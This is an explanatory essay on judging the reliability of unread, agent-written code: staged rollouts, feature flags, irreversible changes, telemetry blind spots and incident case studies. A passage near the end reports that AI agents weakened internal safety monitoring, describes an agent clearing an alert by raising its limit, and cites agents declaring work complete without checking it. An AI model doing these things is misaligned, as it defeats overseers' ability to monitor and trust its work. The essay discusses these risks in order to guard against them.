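Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor work without a complete set of prior beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the software meets a certain goal. The method then calculates the result from the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits this statement.

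Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. Developers who begin with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers need 69 million miles, while those who begin with 10% confidence need 476 million.

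The 69 million figure comes from a worst case in which there is a 90% chance that the car just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is barely worse than a human driver. The odds in its favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile, so pn must be about ln(19/9), or 0.75. The rule of three requires pn = 3, so strong prior evidence reduces the required miles without a death by three-quarters. It also means that no amount of driving can support a claim better than the goal the developers started with.

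The same arithmetic applies to a canary, but the 90% is hard to justify for unread code. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on verification and on the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be sound. A team that reads nothing could still count how many of its agents' past changes passed every test and later proved faulty, although it would miss faults that nobody has found yet. It would also lack the prior evidence that comes from reading the code.

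Prior evidence does not make every claim provable. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that people can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Poor records also weaken the method. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. They found that when the log records a failure but not its type, even an attempt to use the data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

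Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, apply this reasoning to staged rollout. They limit early use to keep the risk acceptable, then extend it as safe operation justifies. The size of the next ring therefore depends on the evidence gathered so far rather than on a fixed schedule of 1%, 10% and 50%.

### New versions and new patterns of use

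A period of running without failures is direct evidence only about the version that ran. When the code changes, the team can use that record as evidence about the new version only as far as it can justify believing that the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version of the car must drive, depending on how sure its developers are that it is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the developers are certain, the new version needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The developers can argue only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, which is weaker than the strong argument they had that the old one met its goal.

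Someone who has read a change may have good grounds for that belief, for example if the change only alters the wording of an email. For unread code, the grounds are the tests and the agent's own summary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about machine-learning components, arguing that data from earlier versions probably cannot support a claim about a new one because nobody can explain the models well enough. Ordinary code differs in that a person could still read it.

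At 20 releases a day, each version of the shop's software handles only about 500,000 requests, including those after full release, before the next one replaces it. A canary of 5,000 requests has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubled error rate. Faults that pass become part of the old version, which serves as the control group for the next release. If every release added one failure per 100,000 requests, no single canary would be likely to detect it, but the error rate would double from 0.1% to 0.2% in 100 releases, or five days. Comparing each release against a fixed target, or against a version from a month ago, would reveal the drift.

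A period of healthy running is also evidence only about the pattern of use that produced it. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out. For a given input and internal state, a program is either right or wrong, and chance comes from the inputs it happens to receive. A failure rate therefore depends on how people use the program as well as on its code. The negative-price fault in the shop's discount code causes no failures while coupons stay small, so a year of running would not reveal it. When somebody sends out €50 coupons, the failure rate rises even though nobody has changed the code.

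*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much evidence still counts when conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in winter without failure and will now drive in summer. Dangerous situations make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, so an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Even then, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Evidence from easy conditions is harder to apply to difficult ones, because the assessor has no reason to expect the new conditions to be no worse. A shop faces this problem if it tests its new checkout in a quiet week in February and relies on the result for the November sales.

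## What do feature flags add, and which changes can they not undo?

A fault triggered only by the November sales may appear long after the canary has ended. If the shop made the change in February and has released 20 times a day since, reinstalling the version from before the change would also undo more than 5,000 later releases. With a feature flag, the shop can turn off that one piece of behaviour and keep everything else. But a flag only changes what the program does next, so it cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted record.

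### How a flag works

A feature flag lets a program choose between two pieces of code. The shop keeps both price calculations in the program, which runs the new one if the flag is on for the customer and the old one otherwise. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) distinguishes the point where the code branches from the "toggle router", the part of the program that determines whether the flag is on. The router may read a fixed file or fetch its rules from a central service where staff can edit them.

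In an example from Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts*, the documentation for one such service, every customer on the "enterprise" plan gets a new checkout, and so do 25% of everyone else. A team using these rules has to leave enterprise customers out of any canary comparison, because none of them still use the old checkout.

A percentage rule should give a customer the same answer on every page. Flag services manage this without storing a list of names by using a hash, a calculation that turns text into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same text. CraftQuest's *How Bucketing Works* shows the formula in one plug-in:

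bucket = hash(customer ID + ":" + flag name) mod 100

The last step keeps the remainder after division by 100, so every customer lands in a bucket from 0 to 99. A 30% release covers buckets 0 to 29. If the team raises it to 50%, the customers who already had the feature keep it, as Datadog's *Traffic Splitting* explains for a similar method. Including the flag's name gives each flag a different canary group, the first 1% of customers.

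If the program doesn't supply a customer ID, Cloudflare's service picks a bucket at random on each request. In a 25% release, two page loads would get different flag values 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). A loyalty member might see €54 in the basket and €60 at checkout, and no error would appear in the logs.

Flags also let a team run new code in production and discard its output, as with shadow traffic. arc42's *Feature Toggles* calls this dark launching. *Decoupling Deployment and Release* (Tiwari, 2013) traces the term to Facebook, whose engineers simulated the load of many real users before a launch. The shop could price every order with both the old and new code, charge the old price and log the differences. This suits unread code quite well, since someone who knows the discount policy can judge a list of prices without reading the program. But the team must make sure the hidden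 calculation doesn't send messages or alter records.

A kill switch is a flag that operators keep so they can turn something off quickly. Hodgson advised an online retailer that could switch off many non-critical parts of its purchasing pages just before a high-demand product launch.

Turning a flag off is fast because the old code is still on every machine, alongside the new code. To redeploy, the team has to copy a version to each machine and restart the program there. Valentinyi-Harmath, in *Vibe Coding Best Practices*, says that turning off a flag takes seconds, while redeploying takes minutes to hours. She writes for ConfigCat, which sells a flag service, and her estimate assumes that machines pick up new settings immediately. Hodgson prefers to store flag settings with the code and change them by redeploying where possible, which puts them through the usual checks but gives up the speed.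 The flag must also exist before an outage because, as paddo points out, adding one during the outage requires the deployment the team wants to avoid.

### Untested combinations and forgotten flags

A program with n independent on-off flags has 2ⁿ possible configurations. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted 155 active flags in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and 403 in GitLab, a platform for software development. That gives Kubernetes alone about 5 × 10⁴⁶ configurations, so nearly all will remain untested.

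Hodgson considers this less alarming than it looks, because most flags don't interact and most releases change only one. He recommends testing the settings the team expects to use in production, then the same settings with the new flags off. Many teams also test with everything on. This advice is sensible if interactions are rare, but a team that has not read the code has little basis for judging whether they are.

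Suppose the shop adds a second flag that lets customers enter two coupons. The old calculation uses only the largest discount, so two €20 coupons on a €25 basket leave €5 to pay. With the new calculation and one coupon, a member pays €4.50. With both flags on, a member who enters both coupons gets a price of −€13.50. If each flag is on for a separate, random 1% of customers, only one customer in 10,000 has both, which is about ten orders a day, few of them with two coupons. Both canaries would probably look healthy, and the fault would affect more customers as the two releases widened.

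Old flags add to the number of possible combinations of flag settings. Hodgson says flags for releasing a feature should generally last no more than a week or two. In Tërnava's data, the median flag life was 185 days in GitLab and 734 in Kubernetes. Kubernetes developers added 603 flags and removed 448 in about eight and a half years, a net increase of 155. Re-sorting the list counted as both removal and addition, which inflates the two totals but not the net increase.

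Valentinyi-Harmath advises putting every AI-generated feature that reaches production behind a flag. If the shop did this for 20 changes a day and removed each flag after two weeks, it would have 280 flags at any time, or 3,700 if each lasted 185 days. *Feature Flag*, a page on Fowler's website, instead recommends release flags only when a team can neither release in small steps nor hide a feature by adding its button last.

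The delivery company DoorDash treats a flag as stale after 90 days without modification, with some exceptions, and automatically assigns its creator a ticket to deal with it. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that ordinary tools struggle to remove flags because the flag's name, the lookup and the code it controls sit in different files, and tools that analyse only syntax cannot follow the connections. DoorDash has turned to AI agents for this work, but their edits can introduce faults too. Each removal also takes away an off switch, so a shop that deleted its discount flag after two weeks could not use it to turn off the discount in November.

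### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Leaving old code in place can be far more expensive. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a reused flag activated code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. These findings come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

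Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that the router would stop once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest it.

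In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its old flag. Knight installed it in stages, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked.

When the programme opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades.

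Installing the code in stages gave Knight little protection, because the flagged orders did not arrive until 1 August and the release then happened all at once. The telemetry included a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers while orders were still arriving with the flag on, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. Rolling back to an old version is safe only if the current flag settings have the same effect in that version.

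The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A new flag name would also have helped, since the eighth server would have had no code that responded to it. An agent choosing a flag name faces the same danger if an old use of that name remains on a machine or in a file it cannot see.

### A flag change is also a production change

Teams often change settings more freely than code. The Morning Paper's *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) describes thousands of configuration changes a day and calls configuration errors a major source of the site's outages. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of phone apps at Meta, Facebook's parent company, commit configuration changes about 15 times as often as code. paddo observes that more people can usually change settings than code, and with less review.

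Meta therefore runs canaries on settings too, and its *Trust But Canary* (2026) discusses the practice. For phone apps, the first stage covers 0.5% of targeted users and the second covers 50% for four hours. In one month, 81,014 canaries caught 15 bugs, all at the second stage. The small first stage missed them because phones vary so much and few people use any one feature during the test. Meta caught these bugs only after the bad settings had reached a large share of targeted users.

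An emergency switch can have bugs of its own. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was gradually raising a memory limit when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. They turned the tool off with a kill switch, which reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reported that nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule. The program skipped the rule as intended, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it crash when it looked for the rule's results. For about 25 minutes, the failure affected customers accounting for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare has since changed how it distributes settings, and its *Code Orange* says that the completed work would have avoided the outage.

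A team can reduce this risk by turning each flag off during the canary, while few customers have the feature. That tests the switch and shows whether the old code still works with data the new code has written.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's outage began with code that had an off switch but no flag for turning it on gradually. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's post-incident report. On 29 May, Google added a new check to Service Control, the program that decides whether requests to its cloud services are authorized and within their usage limits. The region-by-region rollout caused no trouble because the code would run only when somebody added a particular kind of policy.

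On 12 June somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code had no error handling for a missing value, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The off switch was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes. In some larger regions, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they all depended on. Turning off the faulty code did not clear this overload, and recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

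Google's report says that a flag would have allowed it to catch the fault in staging, the test environment before production. That seems too confident, because turning on the flag would have exposed the fault only if a policy with blank fields was also present. If the flag had been on in every region by 12 June and no such policy had appeared before then, the outage would have been the same. The flag would have limited the damage if it had still been off in most regions when the policy arrived. Google also promised to handle errors better and to distribute policy data in steps, and either change could have contained the failure even with the flag on everywhere.

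### Changes that no switch reverses

Some effects remain after the team has turned off the code that caused them.

| Change | What remains after the switch | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or rewritten data | Missing or altered records, which the old code may be unable to use | Add the new format before removing the old; keep tested backups |
| Money moved | Payments and trades already made | Correcting transactions; limits on amounts |
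| Messages sent | Emails and notifications that people have received | A correction; a delay before sending |
| Leaked data | Copies in other people's hands | Restrict what the code can read; replace exposed passwords |
| Installed mobile versions | Old apps on users' phones | Ship risky features switched off |
| Cached content | Stored copies in browsers and delivery networks | Short expiry times; clearing the caches the team controls |

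A staged rollout still limits the damage. If the shop's new code exposes addresses, a 1% canary leaks the details of at most 10,000 customers instead of a million, though those 10,000 cannot get their privacy back.

Feature flags, like app updates, are slow to reach phones. Guo and colleagues found that 1% of installations of Meta's largest Android app were more than 987 days old. Meta can change settings remotely, but in one experiment 26% of reads returned a new value after 4 hours, and 85% after 24. In 2016 a developer accidentally set the number of comments to load to 0 instead of 25. Meta quickly fixed the value on the server, but most phones took more than a day to receive it. Meta later built an emergency push that can force the app to restart, and uses it about once a quarter.

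For stored data, paddo recommends adding the new thing before removing the old and keeping both working for long enough to change course. Suppose the shop stores one discount per order and now needs two, one for the coupon and one for membership. It can proceed in this order:

1. Add two new fields and leave the old one alone.
2. Have the program write to all three fields.
3. Fill in the new fields for past orders.
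4. Use a flag to start reading from the new fields.
5. After some weeks, stop writing to the old field.
6. Delete the old field.

The shop can safely turn the flag off until step 5. After that, the old field still exists but has no values for recent orders, so the old code would give wrong answers. Turning the flag off therefore becomes unsafe before anyone deletes anything.

A correcting transaction, such as a refund, is a new action that compensates for an earlier one. paddo advises writing the code for it in advance. The shop would also need to record which calculation it used for each order, or it could not tell whom to repay. Some losses are impractical to correct. For example, a shop that undercharged 10,000 customers by €2 each is unlikely to ask for the money.

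Backups have limits too. If the shop copies its database at 3 a.m. and discovers damage at 5 p.m., restoring the copy loses 14 hours of orders, or about 58,000 if they arrive evenly. With a log of every change since the copy, the team can replay the changes, provided it can identify and skip the damaging ones. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and an unnoticed fault has been altering records for 40, every copy contains damage. Until somebody has practised a full restore, the team doesn't know whether the copies are complete or how long recovery takes.

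### Can a team sort changes it has not read?

A team that uses reversibility to decide which changes may go unread must judge reversibility without reading the changes. A program can catch the obvious irreversible changes by looking for commands that delete a database field, calls to a payment or email service, and new mobile versions. It will miss indirect effects, such as those of the shop's discount change, which contains no payment command but alters what the shop charges to customers' cards. The code linking the calculation to the payment may be spread across several files, like the flag code at DoorDash.

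An AI reviewer could follow more of these links, but wrongly passing an irreversible change would be worse than wrongly holding back a reversible one, because the shop can permanently lose data or money instead of just some time. Suppose one of the shop's 20 daily changes is irreversible. A reviewer that wrongly passes 10% of irreversible changes would let one through every ten days, on average. If it also wrongly holds back 10% of the reversible ones, people would have about three changes a day to read instead of 20.

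Restricting permissions is more dependable than predicting what the code will do. The shop can run new code under an account that cannot delete records or send email, and cap the total refunds it can issue. These limits hold even if everyone has misunderstood the change. They don't help when the code needs a dangerous permission to do its job. For example, a program that sets prices must be allowed to change them, so it can still set wrong ones.

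The team can also test reversibility. It makes two copies of the system, turns the flag on and then off in one of them, and sends both the same simulated orders throughout. Any lasting difference in their databases, or in the messages and payments they tried to send, is an effect that turning the flag off did not undo. The team can run this test without reading the code, but someone has to decide which differences matter. The test would still miss an irreversible step that the simulated orders never trigger, such as a routine that deletes accounts after a year without a purchase.

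## What can telemetry see, and which faults leave no trace in it?

A team can turn off a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and telemetry reveals a fault only if it affects something the team chose to measure. Most teams measure crashes and delays, so they usually find those quickly. But these measurements don't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that arrives promptly and without raising an error.

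### One failed payment and one wrong price

Suppose a loyalty member at the online shop pays for an €80 basket with a €20 coupon. The request passes through the basket, discount and payment programs, and the payment program sends a charge request to an outside card processor. The processor doesn't respond, so the request times out after three seconds. Another member then buys the same basket with the same coupon. This payment succeeds, but the agent-written code applies the coupon and the loyalty discount in the wrong order, so the member pays €52 instead of €54.

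| Telemetry | Payment that times out | Payment at the wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Failed checkouts rise by one, and so do checkouts slower than two seconds | Successful checkouts rise by one; response time is normal |
| Log | 20:14:10, error, order 88213, card processor timed out | 20:14:12, order 88214 paid, €52.00 |
| Trace | Basket 20 ms, discount 15 ms, payment 3,040 ms, including 3,000 ms waiting for the processor | Basket 20 ms, discount 15 ms, payment 140 ms |

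For the failed payment, the metrics show how many checkouts are failing but not whose. The log identifies the order and the reason for the failure, and the trace shows how long each step took. Programs usually attach the same identifier to a request's log entries and its trace, so an engineer can go from one to the other.

The only evidence of the wrong price is the €52.00 in the log, and only a person or program that knows the correct price can recognise it as wrong. If the program had logged just "paid", there would be no evidence. Storage limits can also remove evidence, because logs and traces grow with traffic and busy services often keep only a sample. A team might keep every trace with an error or a long delay and 1% of the others. That rule would keep the failed payment's trace but discard 99% of the traces for wrongly priced orders.

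### Objectives and alerts

A service-level objective is a target for a measurement over a set period. The shop might aim for 99.9% of checkouts to succeed within two seconds over 30 days. At 100,000 orders a day, that allows 3,000 failed or slow checkouts out of three million. Engineers call this allowance the error budget.

An alert notifies someone when a measurement crosses a limit. The shop expects about 100 failures on an ordinary day, so it could set alerts on how fast failures use up the error budget rather than on each failure. A fault that breaks 1% of checkouts uses the budget ten times too fast and exhausts it in three days. The shop might wake an engineer if failures use up 2% of the budget, or 60 checkouts, in an hour, and leave slower losses until the morning.

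An objective for the whole shop can hide a complete failure for a small group. If every payment with one bank's cards failed, and those cards accounted for 0.05% of orders, 50 customers a day would be unable to pay, but the shop would use only half its error budget. The discount fault uses none of that budget, even though the shop loses €10,000 a day if 5,000 daily orders combine membership with a coupon.

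### Declining quality: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Quality is especially hard to monitor when a service produces text or code, because a poor answer may differ from a good one only in ways a reader would notice. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. The company's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and that its impact grew from 29 August. It reports that another bug lasted from 26 August to 5 September.

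The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three problems. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. In each case the user still received an answer, so a count of failed requests would not have included them. Users noticed the decline, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says it first looked like normal variation. Anthropic opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and credited detailed user reports with helping to identify the bugs.

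Users again noticed a decline in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces it to three changes in products including Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay. Users said the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.
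- On 26 March it changed what happened when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The program was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The fix came after 15 days.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

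The first change was a deliberate trade-off that improved response time, the easier quality to measure. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. By 14 April the complaints had become a news story, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026).

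Several human and automated code reviews missed the March bug, as did several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. When Anthropic later ran an AI reviewer on the faulty changes and the related code, the reviewer found the bug with the newer Opus 4.7 model but not with Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but because the changes were already known to be faulty, the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

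The bug had one measurable side effect. Because it deleted the reasoning, requests could no longer reuse stored results, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A graph of reuse in resumed sessions might have revealed the fault, but somebody would have needed a reason to look at those sessions separately.

### Failure outside the watched measures: Optus

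Early on 18 September 2025, engineers working for Optus, an Australian telecommunications company, took a gateway out of service for a firewall upgrade without redirecting its traffic. Ordinary calls failed briefly, then reconnected through other gateways, but only 150 of 605 attempted calls to 000, the emergency number, got through. Information Age (2026) reports that the outage has since been linked to two deaths.

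TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* recounts the findings of an independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which hid a failure confined to a few states and territories. Other signals did reveal the problem. An alert went off within minutes, but Optus's contractor Nokia attributed it to the planned firewall work. After a second alert, Optus opened an incident and asked whether that work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Engineers checking the finished work then overlooked a rising rate of failed calls.

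From 10:13 a.m., five customers told Optus that they could not reach 000. Call centre staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and escalated none of the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m., about 13 hours after the failure began. Twenty minutes later it declared a major incident, and service returned soon after 2:20 p.m.

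The review blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that alerts are often ambiguous during planned work and that the review never asked why the engineers' decisions made sense to them at the time. For a team that deploys 20 times a day, some recent change could nearly always be a harmless explanation for an alert, so telling engineers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. A separate measurement for each state would have made this alert much harder to dismiss.

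### A security hole: the xz backdoor

A security hole may have no effect on a service until an attacker uses it, and even then the attacker's requests may look ordinary. In early 2024 somebody hid a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools for Linux. It affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first infected version to late February and the second to 9 March.

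The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor because logins on his Debian Linux system were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a rejected login took 0.807 seconds with the infected library and 0.299 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected version appeared. By then the infected library had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

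An alert for logins slower than two seconds would have missed the extra half second, and so would a count of failed logins. A canary comparison of login times could have detected it, but an engineer who found no other problem might have accepted it as a harmless slowdown, whereas Freund investigated the cause.

The discovery also depended on the attacker's mistakes. According to Freund, the second version tried to work around the Valgrind errors and crashes that the first had caused. A backdoor that caused no errors, crashes or delay could have escaped his notice. Reading the code would not have been a reliable alternative, because the public repository appeared normal. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test files, and one part existed only in the packaged downloads.

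### When an agent writes the code and its instruments

In unread code, an agent may also decide what the program logs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents and people added, edited or removed logging statements, using 4,550 code changes proposed by agents and 3,276 proposed by people in 81 open-source projects. Four projects had no logging changes from either group. In 45 of the other 77 (58.4%), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their proposals than people did, and in 29 they did so in a larger share. The overall gap was modest. About 21% of agents' proposals changed logging, compared with 23% of people's.

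Agents logged errors much as people did, but they logged normal events, such as a completed operation, less often. This matters for silent faults like the shop's wrong price, where the only evidence is the log entry for a normal event. In projects where both agents and people changed logging, agents wrote about 30% more logging statements per 1,000 changed lines, but much of this was because their changes were smaller. In changes of more than 2,500 lines, the two rates were almost equal.

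Asking agents for better logs didn't reliably help. Of 1,308 agent proposals with a visible linked task or project instruction file, only 61 came with instructions about logging. Agents complied with 5 of 15 such requests in task descriptions, which matches the paper's headline figure of 67% non-compliance. They complied with only 3 of 36 requests for more logging in project instruction files, though they may not always have seen the file. The samples are small, and the agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026.

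People made 72.5% of the later edits to agents' logging statements, mostly without mentioning the problem in a review comment. They revised logging in human-written proposals about as often, so this doesn't show that agents' logs were worse. But a team that never opens the code wouldn't make those corrections. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automated checks that block code without adequate logging. Such a check can require a log entry for each payment, but somebody still has to decide what the entry should include, such as the price and the discounts applied.

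A shared misunderstanding is harder to fix than a missing log. If the shop asks its agent for a metric that counts pricing errors, the agent might compare each charge with its own discount calculation. Both would be €52, so the metric would stay at zero however many customers paid the wrong price. A useful metric needs an expected price from another source, such as examples written by the people who set the discount policy. A second agent could write the check from those examples without seeing the code, although it might make the same mistake if an example is ambiguous.

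An agent's record of its own work also needs independent evidence. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 coding-agent sessions and estimated that 23.4% of episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. The edits may have been correct. They propose treating an agent's statement that a task is complete as a claim until separate evidence confirms it.

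An agent with access to the monitoring system could also respond to an instruction to clear an alert by raising the alert's limit instead of repairing the fault. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A team can keep alert rules under an account that its coding agents cannot use and require a person to approve changes to them. These controls protect existing measurements but don't add missing ones.

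### Making silent faults visible

**Business measures** track what a service is meant to achieve, such as revenue, refunds or the average discount. They can reveal a fault even when no one knows which program caused it, but a broad average may hide it. The discount fault costs the shop €2 on 5,000 of its 100,000 daily orders, an average of 10 cents per order. If order values typically vary by €40, chance alone moves the daily average by about 13 cents, so the loss would be hard to see.

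A narrower measure works better, but the team has to write down the expected figure before the release. On the €80 basket, the correct combined discount is 32.5%, and the faulty code gives 35%. The old version gave 25%, so a canary comparison would show a large increase whether the new code was right or wrong.

**Invariants** are conditions that should hold for every order, and the program can check them while it runs. A rule that no price may be negative would stop the order with the €50 coupon described earlier, but not a charge of €52. Catching that charge requires a rule that states the discount policy itself, which amounts to calculating the price a second time. The team must also decide what happens when a check fails. If the program rejects the order, a mistaken rule can block good sales, but if the program only logs the failure, the customer still pays the wrong price. A manager can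 review a page of such rules without reading the program, which is an advantage when no one has read the code.

**Synthetic probes** are automated requests with known correct answers. The shop could buy the €80 basket once a minute with a test account and raise an alert unless the price is €54. This would probably catch the discount fault within a minute of full release, even at night, when few customers are shopping. During a canary, the test account has to be in the canary group, or it will keep testing the old code. The shop also has to cancel the test purchases and leave them out of its sales figures.

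Probes find faults only in the situations they reproduce. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the March bug, partly because of an internal experiment and a change to how the product displayed reasoning. The company has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version. The xz backdoor was harder still to test for, because it checked its environment and didn't always run under the tools engineers use to examine programs.

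Regular test emergency calls from each state could have exposed the Optus failure much sooner. But Surfing Complexity notes that Australian rules require steps to minimise non-genuine emergency calls. Frequent automated calls might therefore need an agreement with the regulator and the emergency services.

**Reconciliation** compares records that different systems made of the same events. Each night the shop could match its orders against the card processor's payments and the warehouse's deliveries. This would reveal customers who had paid twice or never received their goods, but only after the mistake had happened. It would not reveal the wrong price, because the shop's order and the processor's payment would both show €52.

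Optus lacked a quick way to do something similar with emergency calls. It first told the Australian government that the outage had affected up to 10 calls, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* quotes the review's finding that Optus learned of about 100 affected callers only after 8 p.m. and knew by midnight that there were more than 600. Extracting the records had required "complicated engineering". The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has since sued Optus, alleging that it breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times.

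**User complaints** can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. They helped Anthropic find its faults in both years, and Optus's customers reported problems more than three hours before the ambulance service did. A team that records each customer's version and flag settings can more easily notice when complaints cluster around one change. It is reasonable to wait for a cluster when a webpage is slow, but one credible report of a failed emergency call should be enough to prompt a test. Support staff also need a description of the intended behaviour, especially if nobody at the company has read the code and can tell them whether a strange result is a fault.

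Complaints come only from people who notice a problem and mind it enough to report it. A customer whose address has leaked may never find out, and a member who pays €52 instead of €54 has little reason to report the error.

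## Would a staged rollout have prevented the CrowdStrike outage of 2024?

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for Falcon, its security software that companies install to detect attacks, to all its customers at once. The update crashed their computers, so nobody could overlook the fault. Sending it in stages would almost certainly have kept the outage small. It would not have revealed the underlying defect any sooner, because that defect had already passed through a staged rollout in February.

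### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike calls the part of Falcon that runs on each computer the sensor. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine instead of one program. The sensor's code changes only with a new version. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out detection rules called Rapid Response Content, which the Content Interpreter component applies.

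Engineers write each rule by filling in a template with a fixed list of fields. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 added a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a miscount in this template. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

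The miscount did no harm for months. An engineer can fill a field with a specific pattern or with a wildcard, which matches anything, and the interpreter doesn't need to look up a value for a wildcard. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in field 21, and none of the four rules it sent to customers in March and April used that field.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the interpreter tried to fetch the 21st value, but the code had given it a list of only 20 memory addresses, one for each value. The interpreter read whatever came after the end of the list, treated it as another address, and tried to read from there. The address did not point to valid memory, so Windows crashed.

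CrowdStrike used a program called the Content Validator to check every rule before release. But the program checked rules against the template's definition, which wrongly listed 21 fields, so it accepted a pattern in field 21 as valid. An agent's tests can similarly repeat the agent's misreading of a request.

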